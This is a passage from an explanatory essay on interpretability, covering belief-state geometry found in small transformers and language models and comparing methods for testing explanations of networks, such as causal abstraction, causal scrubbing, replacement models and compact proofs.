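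The search's route also matters, though no simple rule fits all the cases. Picbreeder's lineage had found symmetry long before it produced anything like a skull, and later networks inherited that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's algorithm with a finished picture as its target instead of having people choose. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Since the algorithm was the same, this suggests that the fixed target caused some of the added complexity.

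But the Santa Fe group's search had a fixed target and still produced rules with clear strategies. Wolfram also found a case where a greedier search gave a more readable solution. For the lifetime task, he started from an array with the same rule everywhere and always made the single best change, which led to a solution he calls very "mechanical". The same method got stuck on the harder task of computing a function.

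Thompson's circuit shows that whether people can describe an evolved mechanism also depends on which effects the system makes available to evolution. The genetic algorithm could use any physical effect that raised the score, including effects that the chip's designers had meant users to ignore. The automata had no such effects beneath the rule table. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. He wanted reliable circuits, but a circuit that passed would probably also be easier to explain, because it could depend on fewer accidental properties of the hardware.

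## Which of these tools have been used on trained networks?

Most research on trained networks shares only a general aim with the Santa Fe work. Nanda and colleagues, for example, explained their addition network without domains, particles or the theory behind them. Computational mechanics is the main exception. Since 2024, researchers have used it to predict how a transformer's activations should be arranged, and then checked whether they are. (Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input.)

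The Santa Fe group used the theory to describe patterns that the automaton produced. The transformer researchers instead use it to describe the process that produced the training data, and from that work out what a good predictor has to keep track of. Their analysis doesn't use domains, particles or collisions.

### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

The standard test case is a small random process called Mess3, from a 2017 paper by Sarah Marzen and Crutchfield. It has three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3, and emits three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the version described here stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

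An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but can at best keep a probability for each of the three states and update them after every token. This set of probabilities is called the belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, which is the condition that defined causal states.

The update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

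Here η is the row of current probabilities and x is the new token. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from one state to another and emitting x on the way. The **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For token A the table is:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
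| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees an A. The columns add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and multiplying each by 1/3 gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. These add up to 1/3, the chance of seeing an A. Dividing each by 1/3 gives the new belief state, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

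Observing a second A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.975. Observing a B instead would give (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 would then be the most likely, but state 1 would still have a substantial probability because the process rarely changes state.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the belief states from all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network that tracks the process well might contain the same pattern somewhere in its activations.

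### The first experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on this version of Mess3 in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They gave it ten tokens at a time and trained it only to predict the next one. The residual stream is the list of numbers, 64 per token here, that each layer reads and adds its output to.

They then ran the trained network on every possible input and calculated the correct belief state for each. Using ordinary linear regression, they looked for the best map of the form

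b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of 64 activations, b is the three correct probabilities, and W and c are the constants to be fitted. When they applied the map to activations from the last layer, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was around 0.02.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern that isn't really there. To check, the researchers fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and the pattern remained. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, and the map then sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

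One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its belief states can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, which the network was trained to produce anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third, so a good predictor has to remember it even while it makes no difference to the next prediction.

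This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers. The last layer can lose part of it, because only the next token matters there.

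Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the two-random-bits process perfectly, but a linear map cannot recover its belief states. Solving the process therefore doesn't require the linear arrangement found in trained networks. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks carry out the belief update.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update computes each belief state from the one before. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once, and each contribution depends on one token alone. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best a head could do under that restriction.

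The formula starts from the probabilities before any token is seen. For each token, it adds the change that the token would cause if it were the only one seen. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. In Mess3, a token's contribution is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step, where x is the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one.

One of their settings has x = 0.15, so the factor is 0.55, and a probability of 0.6 for the matching token. For the sequence A, B the sum works out as follows:

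| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Change from B | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Change from A, one step old | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact belief state | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and found that the activations right after attention formed the fractal that the approximate formula predicts, which looks different from the exact one. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the exact one. The attention weights fell by the predicted factor with each step back in the sequence.

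The formula also predicts when a single attention head will fail. If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, and a token's contribution has to change sign at every step. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so a token that points to state 1 is evidence against state 1 one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternating pattern. Networks with one head did predict worse in such cases, and their belief patterns were incomplete. Adding a second head that pushed in the opposite direction solved the problem. One number calculated from the process predicts this limit, much as the particle velocities predicted which rows rule B would get wrong.

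The match is best when the matching token has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. With the 2024 settings, the sum for A, B gives state 3 a "probability" of −0.14, so the rest of the layer has more to correct. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for that correction, and they don't know why their predictions for the first two positions in a sequence have the wrong sign.

### Counting evidence for a hidden cause

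In Mess3, how much a past token matters depends mostly on how long ago it appeared. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, removed that regularity by shuffling the tokens. Their data consist of groups of three tokens, one showing the value of a "parent" (plus or minus with equal chance) and two showing the values of its "children". Each child copies the parent with probability p. Each of the three contexts has its own six tokens and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

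If both children come before the parent, a good predictor has to infer the parent from them. With p = 0.8, one plus child makes the odds 4 to 1 that the parent is plus. Two plus children make the odds 16 to 1, and children that disagree leave them even. On a logarithmic scale, each plus child adds one unit of evidence and each minus child subtracts one.

The researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. For each one, they chose one of the three contexts and left this inference from two children to a parent out of the training in that context. The network could succeed there only if something it had learned in the other two contexts carried over. Its error on these cases was about ten times its overall error, but still far below that of a random baseline.

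The mechanism has two steps. First, the attention head roughly averages the two tokens it has received, so two children that agree give the same signal as one child, and two that disagree cancel out. After this step, the network's activations encode the direction of the evidence but not the amount.

The amount affects the output through the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. Each token's activations include a part that identifies which of the three variables the token belongs to. These three parts add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and this part is about half as long after two tokens as after one. This makes the overall size smaller, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and the evidence comes out larger.

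In the left-out cases, the activations shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the trained contexts, which explains why the networks were less confident there than they should have been. After the attention step, the count of the evidence is in the length of something that has no bearing on whether the parent is plus or minus, so anyone looking for a running count would not have found one. Rule A's result is similarly hidden, since only the position of a β shows the winner of a comparison.

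Mohammadpour and Franke also altered the evidence signal directly. With p = 0.8, a plus child should raise the probability of a plus parent to 0.8 and that of a second plus child to 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When they raised or lowered the signal, the two predictions changed together, nearly as Bayes's rule requires.

### Several processes at once

Real data presumably depend on many hidden variables, and tracking every combination of them soon becomes impossible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 possible tokens, whose labels don't show that each token has five parts.

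Each of the five processes needs three numbers to describe it. Tracking them jointly takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, or 242 dimensions because one number is fixed by the others, while tracking them separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in all. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135. The processes also occupied nearly perpendicular directions, so changing the activations for one would barely affect the others.

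The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, and expanded only later to recover the missing information.

Shai and colleagues see their results as a reason for optimism about how networks represent the world, an optimism that Kumar and colleagues had questioned with their hypothesis of fractured and entangled representations. The two sets of results are compatible, because the five processes were separate and tracking them separately was the most efficient solution, while the trained skull network had no such pressure to represent the eyes and mouth separately.

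In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) went on to study processes that affect each other. Their "agents" are small random machines with a memory, and each takes the other's output as its input. In a transformer trained on the exchange between two agents, a linear map recovered the belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the activations for one agent with those from a different history, the network's prediction moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct one for the new history. The method failed for some other processes.

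They then had several agents pass messages round in a circle. With N agents, joint tracking can take up to 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and separate tracking up to 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions against 40. The belief states don't spread evenly over these dimensions, so the researchers compared how many were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation. Joint tracking would have needed 19 for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The networks' counts were within one dimension of those for separate tracking.

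In a different set-up, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the network. An observer who sees everything needs eight dimensions, but one who can't see those actions needs about 22, because they have to consider the two agents together. The networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. Hiding the actions made this system harder to predict, whereas some cellular automata become easier to predict when one ignores fine detail.

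Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents in feedback, so finding that such a description fits shows very little. The fit is informative only if the description needs fewer dimensions than the alternatives, and several descriptions may do equally well.

### Beliefs that a network no longer uses

Companies usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, so that it gives useful answers. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what this further training does to belief states. The paper's hidden process has two variables, and the later training rewards the network for only one of them.

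In one kind of later training, the network learned to imitate example answers that ignored the unrewarded variable. The part of that variable that affects the next token remained 98 per cent as readable from the activations as before, but the variable's effect on the network's decisions fell to 15 per cent of its original size. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original network reached the same reward and preserved the full effect.

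The information disappeared only after 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, ten times the usual length. Even then, the network lost only information that neither the reward nor the next token depended on.

So a linear map can recover a belief state that no longer influences what the network does. The checkerboard in the generation-8 automaton was the same kind of leftover, easy to see but with no effect. Li and colleagues report that information can also stay readable but unused in open language models. This makes the 2024 result harder to interpret, because that result rests on a linear map alone.

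### Language models trained on real text

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had written the process that generated the data, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every input and knew what to look for. Nobody can do that for English, and Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the belief states of a natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so a network could hold them only in compressed form.

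*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used known processes, but tested different networks, six open language models trained on ordinary text. The models received sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to have appeared in their training data. They had to infer each process from the sequence itself, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

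From then on, a linear map recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The researchers fitted each map on 1,000 positions and reported its score on 4,000 held-out positions. Only the held-out score is informative, because one of the models has 4,096 activations per position, enough to fit any 1,000 points perfectly.

However, for three of the four families of process, letters drawn independently of each other also gave surprisingly high scores, so part of the R² reflects only the last few letters. For most processes the real sequences still scored higher, and the gap was larger where the theory predicted it would be.

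The interventions are stronger evidence. Balcells and colleagues wrote a different belief state into the activations at the last ten positions, and the model's predictions moved towards those the new state implies. Writing in a random belief state had no such effect. They tested only processes the models could already predict well, and the smallest model gave weaker results.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies language models that are given numbers instead of letters. The models' estimates lie on curved surfaces in activation space, so editing the activations along a straight line can move them off the surface. This work, too, has so far covered only numerical data.

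Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known variable into ordinary prose. While one language model wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly in one of eight directions. The direction depended on a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text.

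A linear map recovered the correct belief state from the new network with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal observer. A second network, trained on text in which the hidden state jumped at random between all eight, had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising which push is active, and the remaining 0.08 comes from having learned the ring.

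Jerpelea found better evidence for the ring in the average activations for each state. These appeared to lie in a circle, but the circle could have come from traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of state, only a fainter circle remained. Of the 2,520 possible orders for eight states on a ring, the true order fitted best and accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. In the network trained on random jumps, the true order fitted no better than most others.

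Only Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model for belief states without knowing them in advance or planting them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Levinson took 16,384 such features from one layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, grouped them by direction, and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or its equivalent with more corners. Thirteen groups qualified, as did three groups formed at random.

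Any set of features might happen to fill a triangle, so Levinson also tested whether the position in the triangle predicts the next token better than any single feature does, as it should if the position represents a mixture of possibilities. Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three random groups did. This difference is weak evidence. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, three groups picked at random from these sixteen would all be failures about 29 per cent of the time.

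In one group, the corners seemed to stand for the third, first and second person. It was the only group that passed the test and also changed the model's output in the expected way when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner. But it passed only near the corners, whereas a true mixture should show up most clearly in the middle. It scored 0.42 on the pushes, and one random group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. No data set gives the correct value of a variable such as grammatical person at every token.

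### Recurrent networks and neural cellular automata

Recurrent networks resemble the automata more closely than transformers do, because they carry a state forward and update it at every step. According to Shai and colleagues, Keenan Pepper found the belief patterns of both 2024 processes in recurrent networks. The 2026 experiment with five parallel processes also worked on recurrent networks, but the results were less clear. The networks' activations fitted separate tracking of the five processes better than joint tracking, but in wider networks the activations varied along more dimensions than the theory predicts.

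A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so its current state has to hold whatever it will need later. Li and colleagues saw the effect of this when they combined strong weight decay with the penalty for drifting. The recurrent network kept all the information about the part of the unrewarded variable that doesn't affect the next token, while the transformer kept 64 per cent of it.

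The Santa Fe group's tools would best suit neural cellular automata. These keep the grid of cells and the single local rule, but replace the rule table with a small trained network that takes a cell and its neighbours as input. Researchers have trained such automata to grow a chosen picture from one starting cell. Since the same rule applies everywhere, stable regions with moving boundaries could form, as they do under rule A.

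The cells hold continuous numbers, but a domain is defined over a finite set of symbols, so an analyst would first have to sort the numbers into a few classes. A bad choice of classes could hide a domain or create a false one. The limit on the number of collision products also holds only for patterns that repeat exactly. Local causal states are easier to transfer because finding them requires only the record of a run. But two past light cones of continuous numbers will almost never match, so the program would have to group similar cones before counting what follows them.

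One could apply transfer entropy to any network that runs over time, since the measure needs only a record of two signals. But the process with two random bits would cause the same trouble as rule 18, because neither earlier bit alone gives any information about the third. Measuring units jointly can avoid this, though a layer of only 64 units has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

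## How are explanations of networks tested?

The Santa Fe group tested its account by comparing the particle model's success rate with the automaton's. Crutchfield and colleagues took the close match as evidence that particles capture how the automaton computes, but the model and the automaton can have similar average success rates while failing on different rows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for explanations of networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. LIME, a popular method, is meant to meet only the behavioural standard. It fits a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one on inputs close to a chosen example. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that LIME will therefore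 give the same explanation for two networks with the same outputs but different internals.

### Run then translate, or translate then run

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, and it covers what happens inside. Somebody proposes an explanation with a few variables, and a translation from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The explanation passes if two routes always lead to the same place: running the network and translating the result, or translating first and running the explanation. This must also hold after interventions, which fix some part of the network at a chosen value. In symbols,

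τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the explanation, and i is an intervention on the network. ω turns i into the matching intervention on the explanation, Solve computes the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the explanation's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed explanation has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. Four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to each variable.

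To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but sets the four neurons for the first pair to the values they have when the network runs on another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | yes | no | false |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | no | yes | false |
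| Base, with the first-pair neurons from the source | no | no | true |

Each input gives "false" on its own, but the explanation predicts "true" for the mixture. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when replacing either variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable when replacing both. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand to fit the explanation, and their code confirms that the network passes.

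A network that had memorised all 81 answers would also match the explanation on every ordinary input. It would probably fail the swaps, because no group of its neurons would hold the answer for one pair.

When a network learns the task by training, we can't tell from its weights whether it uses this method, and the variables may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations in which swaps have the effects the explanation predicts, and Geiger and colleagues report that it finds one for this task. Because the search chooses the rotation to fit the explanation, the fairest check uses swaps that were not used in the search.

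Few explanations match a trained network exactly, so researchers score how closely they match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Other scores differ in which interventions they include, how they measure closeness, and whether they report the average error or the worst one. The last choice matters for safety because a low average error can hide a rare but serious failure.

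Interchange interventions use only activations that some real input produces. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a network's activations, which can create activations that no real input produces. It can change behaviour by altering activations that are normally the same for every input, so controlling a network this way doesn't show how it normally works.

### A collision with two results

The particle account fails this test for the best synchronising automaton. When the automaton's β and γ particles meet, they produce a δ and a μ in 84 per cent of cases and a ν in the rest. Hordijk and colleagues explain that such a result can depend on the particles' phases, which the particle model ignores.

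Two stretches of cells can both translate to "β meets γ" even though one is about to produce a δ and a μ, and the other a ν. The same rule applies to every cell, so we can shift one stretch until the two collisions happen at the same position.

| Order | First stretch | Second stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Run the cells, then translate | δ and μ | ν |
| Translate, then run the particle model | δ and μ (84%) or ν (16%) | δ and μ (84%) or ν (16%) |

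The cells give a definite result each time, but the particle model starts from the same description in both cases, so any fixed rule for the collision must be wrong about at least one of the two stretches.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example of the same fault. A variable X can be 0 or 1, and Y equals X + 2. Suppose an explanation keeps Y but merges the two values of X into one. When X is 0, Y is 2, but the explanation allows Y to be 2 or 3.

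A model that ignores phases can predict the outcome of the collision correctly 84 per cent of the time by always choosing a δ and a μ. The group's model instead draws the outcome at random with the measured frequencies, so it is correct only 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). The random draw is less accurate for individual collisions, but it produces the right mix of outcomes over many collisions, which is what matters when average scores are compared.

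Adding the phases and the spacing to the description would remove this fault, because together they determine the result. The account would still be approximate because of the particle model's other simplifications. Rows that haven't condensed can't be translated into particles. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a run that ends in a state with no translation counts as a failure. The unlisted pattern in the generation-18 ancestor would therefore count against that ancestor's catalogue whenever a run ended with the pattern still present.

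The test also suggests an experiment on rule A. A ring with one block of 80 0s and one block of 69 1s should end as all 0s. Overwriting ten of the 0s with 1s moves the β and leaves 70 0s and 79 1s, so the particle account then predicts all 1s. Repeating this with many rows, and moving the β by different distances, would test whether its position controls the answer in each row.

### When a higher level predicts itself

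Causal abstraction tests one proposed explanation. One can also ask whether a chosen level of description, such as particles, contains enough to predict its own future. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give several versions of this condition. A level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detail does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

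X is the full system, Z is the higher-level description, and I measures how much one thing tells us about another.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random may move to the other chamber. If the chosen molecule always moves and 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls with probability 3/4. Knowing which 30 they are wouldn't change this probability, so the count is informationally closed.

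In rule A, the number of 1s is not closed, although the density task is about that number. A ring with one block of 77 1s and one of 72 0s ends as all 1s. The earlier ring with an isolated block of 15 1s also has 77 1s, but it ends as all 0s. Knowing how the blocks are arranged helps predict how the count will change.

In the synchronising automaton, a description of particles without their phases also leaves out information. If the list of particles gives no other clue, about 0.63 bits are missing each time a β meets a γ. The actual amount may be smaller, because this condition allows the higher level's whole past to be used, and earlier positions may give some information about the phases.

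Causal closure concerns control rather than prediction. *Emergence* gives the example of changing a computer's software, which reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever the individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two minimal machines that predict the higher level, one using only that level's past and the other using the full detail. The level is causally closed if the machines are equivalent. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed, but the link to control is guaranteed only if researchers can observe the whole system.

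Computational closure compares the epsilon-machine of the higher level with that of the full system. The level is computationally closed if merging states of the full system's machine gives the higher-level machine. For higher levels that depend only on the system's present state, informational closure implies computational closure. The reverse doesn't hold, because the merged machine can match the higher-level machine and still leave out a detail that would improve predictions of the higher level.

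A closed level can also carry no information, as a comparison of two elementary rules shows. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours. Each old cell on a ring is therefore counted three times, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, and the row stores one bit forever. Rule 60 uses only the cell and one neighbour, so each old cell is counted twice and the number of 1s is always even after the first step. Under both rules, whether the number is odd or even can be predicted perfectly from its own past, but under rule 60 it carries no information. Pure noise is also informationally closed, since neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it.

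### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. In the example with four shapes, the first-pair neurons should carry only the information about whether the two shapes match. The network should therefore work just as well if we replace those neurons' activations from two squares with their activations from two triangles.

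The method works backwards from the output. For each connection the explanation includes, the program substitutes activations from a random input that gives the relevant variable the same value. For connections the explanation leaves out, any random input will do. The program repeats this for every part that feeds into those activations. If the network still performs well with almost everything replaced, the details the explanation leaves out don't matter much.

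Researchers usually report the share of the network's performance that remains after scrubbing. Suppose the network's loss is normally 1, rises to 5 with random activations everywhere, and is 2 after scrubbing. The share is then (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75 per cent.

The particle model treats phases similarly, since it takes all meetings of a β and a γ to be interchangeable. This accounts for part of the gap between the model's score and that of the best synchronising rule.

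Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose which activations to swap. It never changes a variable in the explanation to compare the effect with that of a matching change in the network, so it doesn't test what happens when one variable and its counterpart in the network stop matching.

The score also doesn't penalize excess detail. An explanation that treats every input as a separate case allows only swaps that change nothing, so it gets a perfect score without simplifying anything. Because the score is an average, swaps that help on some inputs can hide swaps that do harm on others.

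### Replacement models and their error terms

A replacement model goes further by doing part of the network's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in language models, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder computes with many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. People can often describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

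For a given prompt, the method draws a graph of how features influence each other. The strength of a link is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (how strongly its output drives the later one).

The second factor is the sum of the contributions from every route that leads from the earlier feature to the later one without passing through another MLP. If the activation is 2 and two routes contribute 0.3 and 0.1, the link has a strength of 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.

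With no corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. Agreement is measured on each prompt separately, so mistakes in opposite directions can't cancel, as they can in the particle model's scores. But the replacement can match the top token and still get the rest of the predicted probabilities wrong.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the output the features produced. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the agreement is no evidence that the graph is right.

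The error terms hold everything that the features failed to reproduce. The graph can show that an error term affected the answer, but not what caused the error term, because nothing in the graph feeds into it. A large error term may contain a mechanism that the features miss. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so it traces the information that a head moved but doesn't explain why the head attended to a particular token.

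Evidence for an explanation has to come from interventions on the original model. One of Anthropic's models answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph of its computation includes features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This supports that step of the graph but doesn't test the rest.

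By November 2026, replacement models had become a standard way to find circuits, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists much the same gaps. Transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so a graph may show just part of the mechanism, and it can be too large to read until people prune or group its features. According to the review, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because networks have redundant routes to the same answer. Thompson's evolved chip posed a similar problem, because clamping some of its cells seemed harmless one at a time but not together.

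The review also warns about scores that divide by the effect of removing a part. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the original model, 2.1 with a layer's activations removed, and 2.3 with a reconstruction in their place. The usual formula for recovered loss gives

(2.3 − 2.1)/(2.0 − 2.1) = −2,

or minus 200 per cent. The layer hardly mattered for this behaviour, so dividing by its small effect makes the error look enormous. The review cites 2026 work by Wu and Barez that keeps a related score between 0 and 1.

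It also calls for tests on people. Unlike the other tests, these measure whether an explanation helps people predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. If it does, people who have the explanation should predict better than people who don't.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed another standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then score the proof by how high the bound is and how much computation is needed to check the proof. A good explanation should give a high bound from a short proof.

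The main test case is a small transformer that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The longest proof of its accuracy consists of running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least zero requires no computation and gives no information about the model.

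An explanation allows useful proofs between these extremes. The network's attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore take each possible largest number and bound the worst interference from the smaller ones, without checking every combination. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that fitted the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds.

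The main obstacle was noise that no explanation had captured. Suppose ten unexplained terms can each shift the result by 0.3 in either direction. If they vary independently, their combined shift is typically about 1. A proof must also cover the case where all ten shift the result the same way, for a total of 3. If the right answer leads by 2, the network will nearly always be right, but the worst-case bound of 3 is too large to prove it. An error term in a replacement model causes the same problem, because it is also unexplained and a proof must use its worst case.

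The particle catalogues already contain arguments of this type. For example, the short argument that one synchronising rule can never remove its β particles covers far more of the 2¹⁴⁹ possible rows than anyone could check one by one.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Averages or single inputs? | Interventions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle model | Averages only | None | The first steps, phases, and whether both systems fail on the same rows |
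| Causal abstraction | Single inputs and swaps, usually summed up as an average | On the network and the explanation | Activations that no input produces |
| Informational closure | An average over the system's normal behaviour | None needed to measure it | Whether the level does anything of interest |
| Causal scrubbing | Usually averages | On the network only | The effect of changing a variable in the explanation |
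| Replacement model without error terms | Single prompts, summed up as a match rate | None needed | The causes of attention patterns |
| Replacement model with error terms | One prompt at a time, matched by construction | Needed to test the graph | The causes of error terms and attention patterns |
| Compact proof | An average, with a guarantee that covers every input | None | Inputs outside the stated set |

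No test in the table replaces all the others. A list of memorised answers reproduces every output but fails interchange interventions. An explanation as detailed as the network itself gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing, but the proof it gives is as long as a brute-force proof. Compact proofs offer the strongest guarantee, but so far only for networks much smaller than those replacement models can describe.

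Causal abstraction would add the most to the particle account, because it compares the two systems row by row, including after changes to the cells. It is also easier to apply there than in most networks, because the filter translates cells into particles and a program can overwrite any cell.

### From a test result to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026) that better tools won't settle what researchers can justifiably conclude from a result. They set out the steps between an observation and a claim about mechanism, and draw on neuroscience to show where people have skipped one. All the steps depend on measurement, since a different way of altering activations or scoring the output can change the result.

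Researchers first choose what to look at, such as neurons, features or circuits. Hu and colleagues want them to treat this choice as a hypothesis, because finding tidy neurons doesn't show that the behaviour is organised by neuron. The GP rule's long list of possibly redundant domains is a good example from the automata.

Researchers who find information in a network still have to show that the network uses it. Recovering a belief state with a linear map doesn't show this, and neither did seeing a checkerboard in the generation-8 automaton. Even when removing a part changes the network's behaviour, the part's role is still uncertain. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once because the sudden change disturbs other circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. In a related effect, later components of a language model partly compensate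 when researchers remove an attention head. To identify a part's role, researchers need to predict which other quantities should change, when, and by how much.

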